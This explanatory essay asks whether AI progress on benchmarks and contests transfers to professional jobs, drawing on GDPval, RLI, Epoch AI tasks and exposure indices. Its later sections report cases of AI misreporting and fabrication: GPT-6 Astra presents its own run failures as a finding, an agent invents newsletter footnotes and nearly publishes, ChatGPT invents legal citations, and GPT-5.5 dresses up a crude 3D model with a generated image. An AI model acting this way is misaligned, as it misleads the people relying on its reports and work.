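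The kind of output is a better explanation. GDPval tasks mostly require documents, spreadsheets and slides, which language models can produce as text or code. RLI projects often require a 3D model or an animation, and an agent has to view its work in specialized software to find mistakes. The early tests also gave models only one hour per project and little of the right software. Later tests allowed up to 24 hours, provided more than 30 professional programs, and added a second agent to criticize the first one's work. Part of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore came from better test conditions.

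Epoch AI's tasks are mostly the kind of digital work that models do well, but they are difficult because the model has to gather context and infer the organization's standards from examples. Even with many samples of Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart where a staff designer made a simple one. In GDPval, by contrast, the instructions and attached files contain all the necessary information, and the work ends when the model submits a file.

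GDPval graders choose the better of two finished pieces of work, whereas an employer decides whether the work is good enough to use. A report with an error could beat a professional's worse report and still be unusable.

### Do abilities rise together?

If AI models that are good at mathematics were also good at professional work, success at one would help predict success at the other. The evidence for such a link seems strong at first. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan and colleagues analyzed dozens of language models and found that a single factor accounted for about 80% of the variation in their scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. Epoch AI's overall index relies on a similar pattern.

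Much of this pattern arises because larger and newer models are better at nearly everything, so it doesn't show that improving one skill improves another. A forecaster needs to know whether a model that is unusually good at one skill for its general level is also unusually good at another. Scores from OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra allow a small check, comparing FrontierMath's hardest tier with AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists as a test of professional work.

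| Model | FrontierMath Tier 4 | AutomationBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 41.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 31.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% | 26.9% |

The correlation between the two columns is about 0.5, but it comes entirely from GPT-6 Astra, which scores highest in both. Among the other four models, the correlation is −0.2. Five models are too few for any firm conclusion, but Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 have the same mathematics score, and one scores almost twice as high as the other on professional work.

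Other comparisons of leading models show similar differences. On Epoch AI's indexes, Lee found that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by two points overall but trailed it by three on software engineering. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks but judged it bad at software engineering. Results can differ even between two tests of the same profession. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 73.8% on the programming test DeepSWE, within a point of the leader, but only 19.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, about a third of GPT-6 Astra's score.

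### A formula linking games to jobs

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans made the most systematic attempt to connect AI's progress at particular skills with jobs. They published a first version in 2018 and a fuller one in 2021. The 2021 version uses ten applications of AI, including strategy games, image recognition, translation and speech recognition. Online workers judged whether each application was related to each of 52 human abilities, such as memorization or finger dexterity. An ability's exposure is the sum of its links to the ten applications. An occupation's exposure is then a weighted average:

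sum of (ability's exposure × importance × level) / sum of (importance × level)

Importance and level come from a US government database that describes how much each occupation relies on each ability. For example, a job might use one ability with an exposure of 6 and a weight (importance times level) of 12, and another with an exposure of 2 and a weight of 4. The job's exposure would be (6 × 12 + 2 × 4) / (12 + 4), or 5.

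The method ranked genetic counselors, financial examiners and actuaries near the top and dancers and fitness trainers near the bottom. This was a good prediction for 2021, before ChatGPT. The well-known 2013 ranking by Frey and Osborne had put many low-paid manual jobs at high risk, but AI has since made much more progress with office work.

The method has been less successful at predicting employment. Felten, Raj and Seamans found that more exposed occupations in the 2010s had slightly higher wage growth and no clear change in employment. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues found that US workplaces with more exposed jobs cut back on hiring for non-AI positions, but they found no measurable effect on whole occupations or industries. In Europe, Stefania Albanesi and colleagues found that exposed occupations' share of employment rose between 2011 and 2019. All these results predate capable language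 models. They also don't contradict the method, which measures how much AI could affect a job, not whether the effect will be good or bad for workers.

More fundamentally, the method assumes the transfer hypothesis rather than testing it, because its links between AI applications and human abilities are the opinions of online workers. The MIT study of text-based tasks provides a rough check. In that study, AI did best in repair jobs, which have low exposure, and worst in law, which has high exposure.

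### What breaks the link

Test questions specify the problem to solve, but at work the most important problem may be one that nobody mentioned. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) describes a client, Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. Up to $250,000 of the profit is tax-free if the seller lived there for at least two of the five years before the sale. An AI agent correctly answered that both dates qualify, but it didn't warn Anna that the tax break would expire around the end of August 2027, which could matter a great deal if the sale fell through. An examiner would have marked the agent's answer correct. Surge AI sells tests and training data, so it has an interest in showing such gaps, but a good accountant would certainly have mentioned the deadline.

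Reliability is another obstacle, because small failure rates compound in office work as they do in a robot's chores. A model that meets each of ten independent requirements 65% of the time will meet all ten about 1% of the time. At 95% each, it will still miss at least one about 40% of the time. In practice failures tend to cluster, so a model would meet all ten more often than these figures suggest. Still, compounding failures are why a model can score close to human level on a checklist without saving its users much work.

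Some mistakes are also hard for the model itself to notice. In one of Epoch AI's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and allowed them too little text, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Hong and colleagues could correct this only because someone experienced with such experiments read the result.

Using a second AI to check the work doesn't yet solve the problem. On the RLI, an automated judge approved 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges approved 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator alongside a crude 3D model. Noticing the 3D model's flaws required opening it in the right software, the kind of work agents still do badly.

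Professionals who remain liable for AI's mistakes also have to check its work, which can take much of the time the AI saved. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes how the researcher Anson Ho let an agent prepare a newsletter with more than ten thousand subscribers. The agent made up the footnotes, and at one point its cursor hovered over the publish button. Ho had to be ready to intervene, so the agent hadn't freed anyone to do other work.

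Finally, a job consists of many tasks, and its hardest part changes as AI takes over the others. Ho gives the example of podcast interviews. If AI learns to write better questions in advance, the host's main contribution becomes asking good follow-up questions during the conversation. Forecasters who say a job "is just" one task will therefore tend to expect automation too early. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers Claude Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, but adds that this leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

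### Have general models strengthened the link?

General-purpose models have made it faster to transfer AI from contests to professional work. After Watson won *Jeopardy!*, IBM had to spend years building largely new products for hospitals. A language model that does well in a mathematics contest can attempt a tax return right away. Improvements in how it follows instructions or checks its reasoning can help with both tasks.

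But this also makes an individual win less informative. GPT-4o won or tied 13.7% of its comparisons on GDPval, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. Models released less than two years later reached 74%. AI improved at these tasks even though most of the 44 occupations, including account manager and private investigator, have no famous contest in which it could first have beaten the best humans. AI now succeeds at short, self-contained office tasks so often that a previous win in a related skill can add little to a prediction. Success is still uncommon on long visual projects, despite AI's wins in games and exams.

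The evidence so far suggests that forecasters should consider how closely the professional task resembles what AI has already done. Open conjectures are similar in form to contest problems, but handling a client's tax affairs is unlike taking a bar exam. The number of hours people practice doesn't measure this resemblance, so taking it into account can't make the hypothesis correct.

AI may still be improving quickly at less tidy work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced time horizons, found that models did much worse on loosely structured tasks than on tidy ones, but it found little evidence that they were improving more slowly on the somewhat more realistic tasks it examined. Epoch AI has seen progress one task at a time. Its researchers dropped a basic chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable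 chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.
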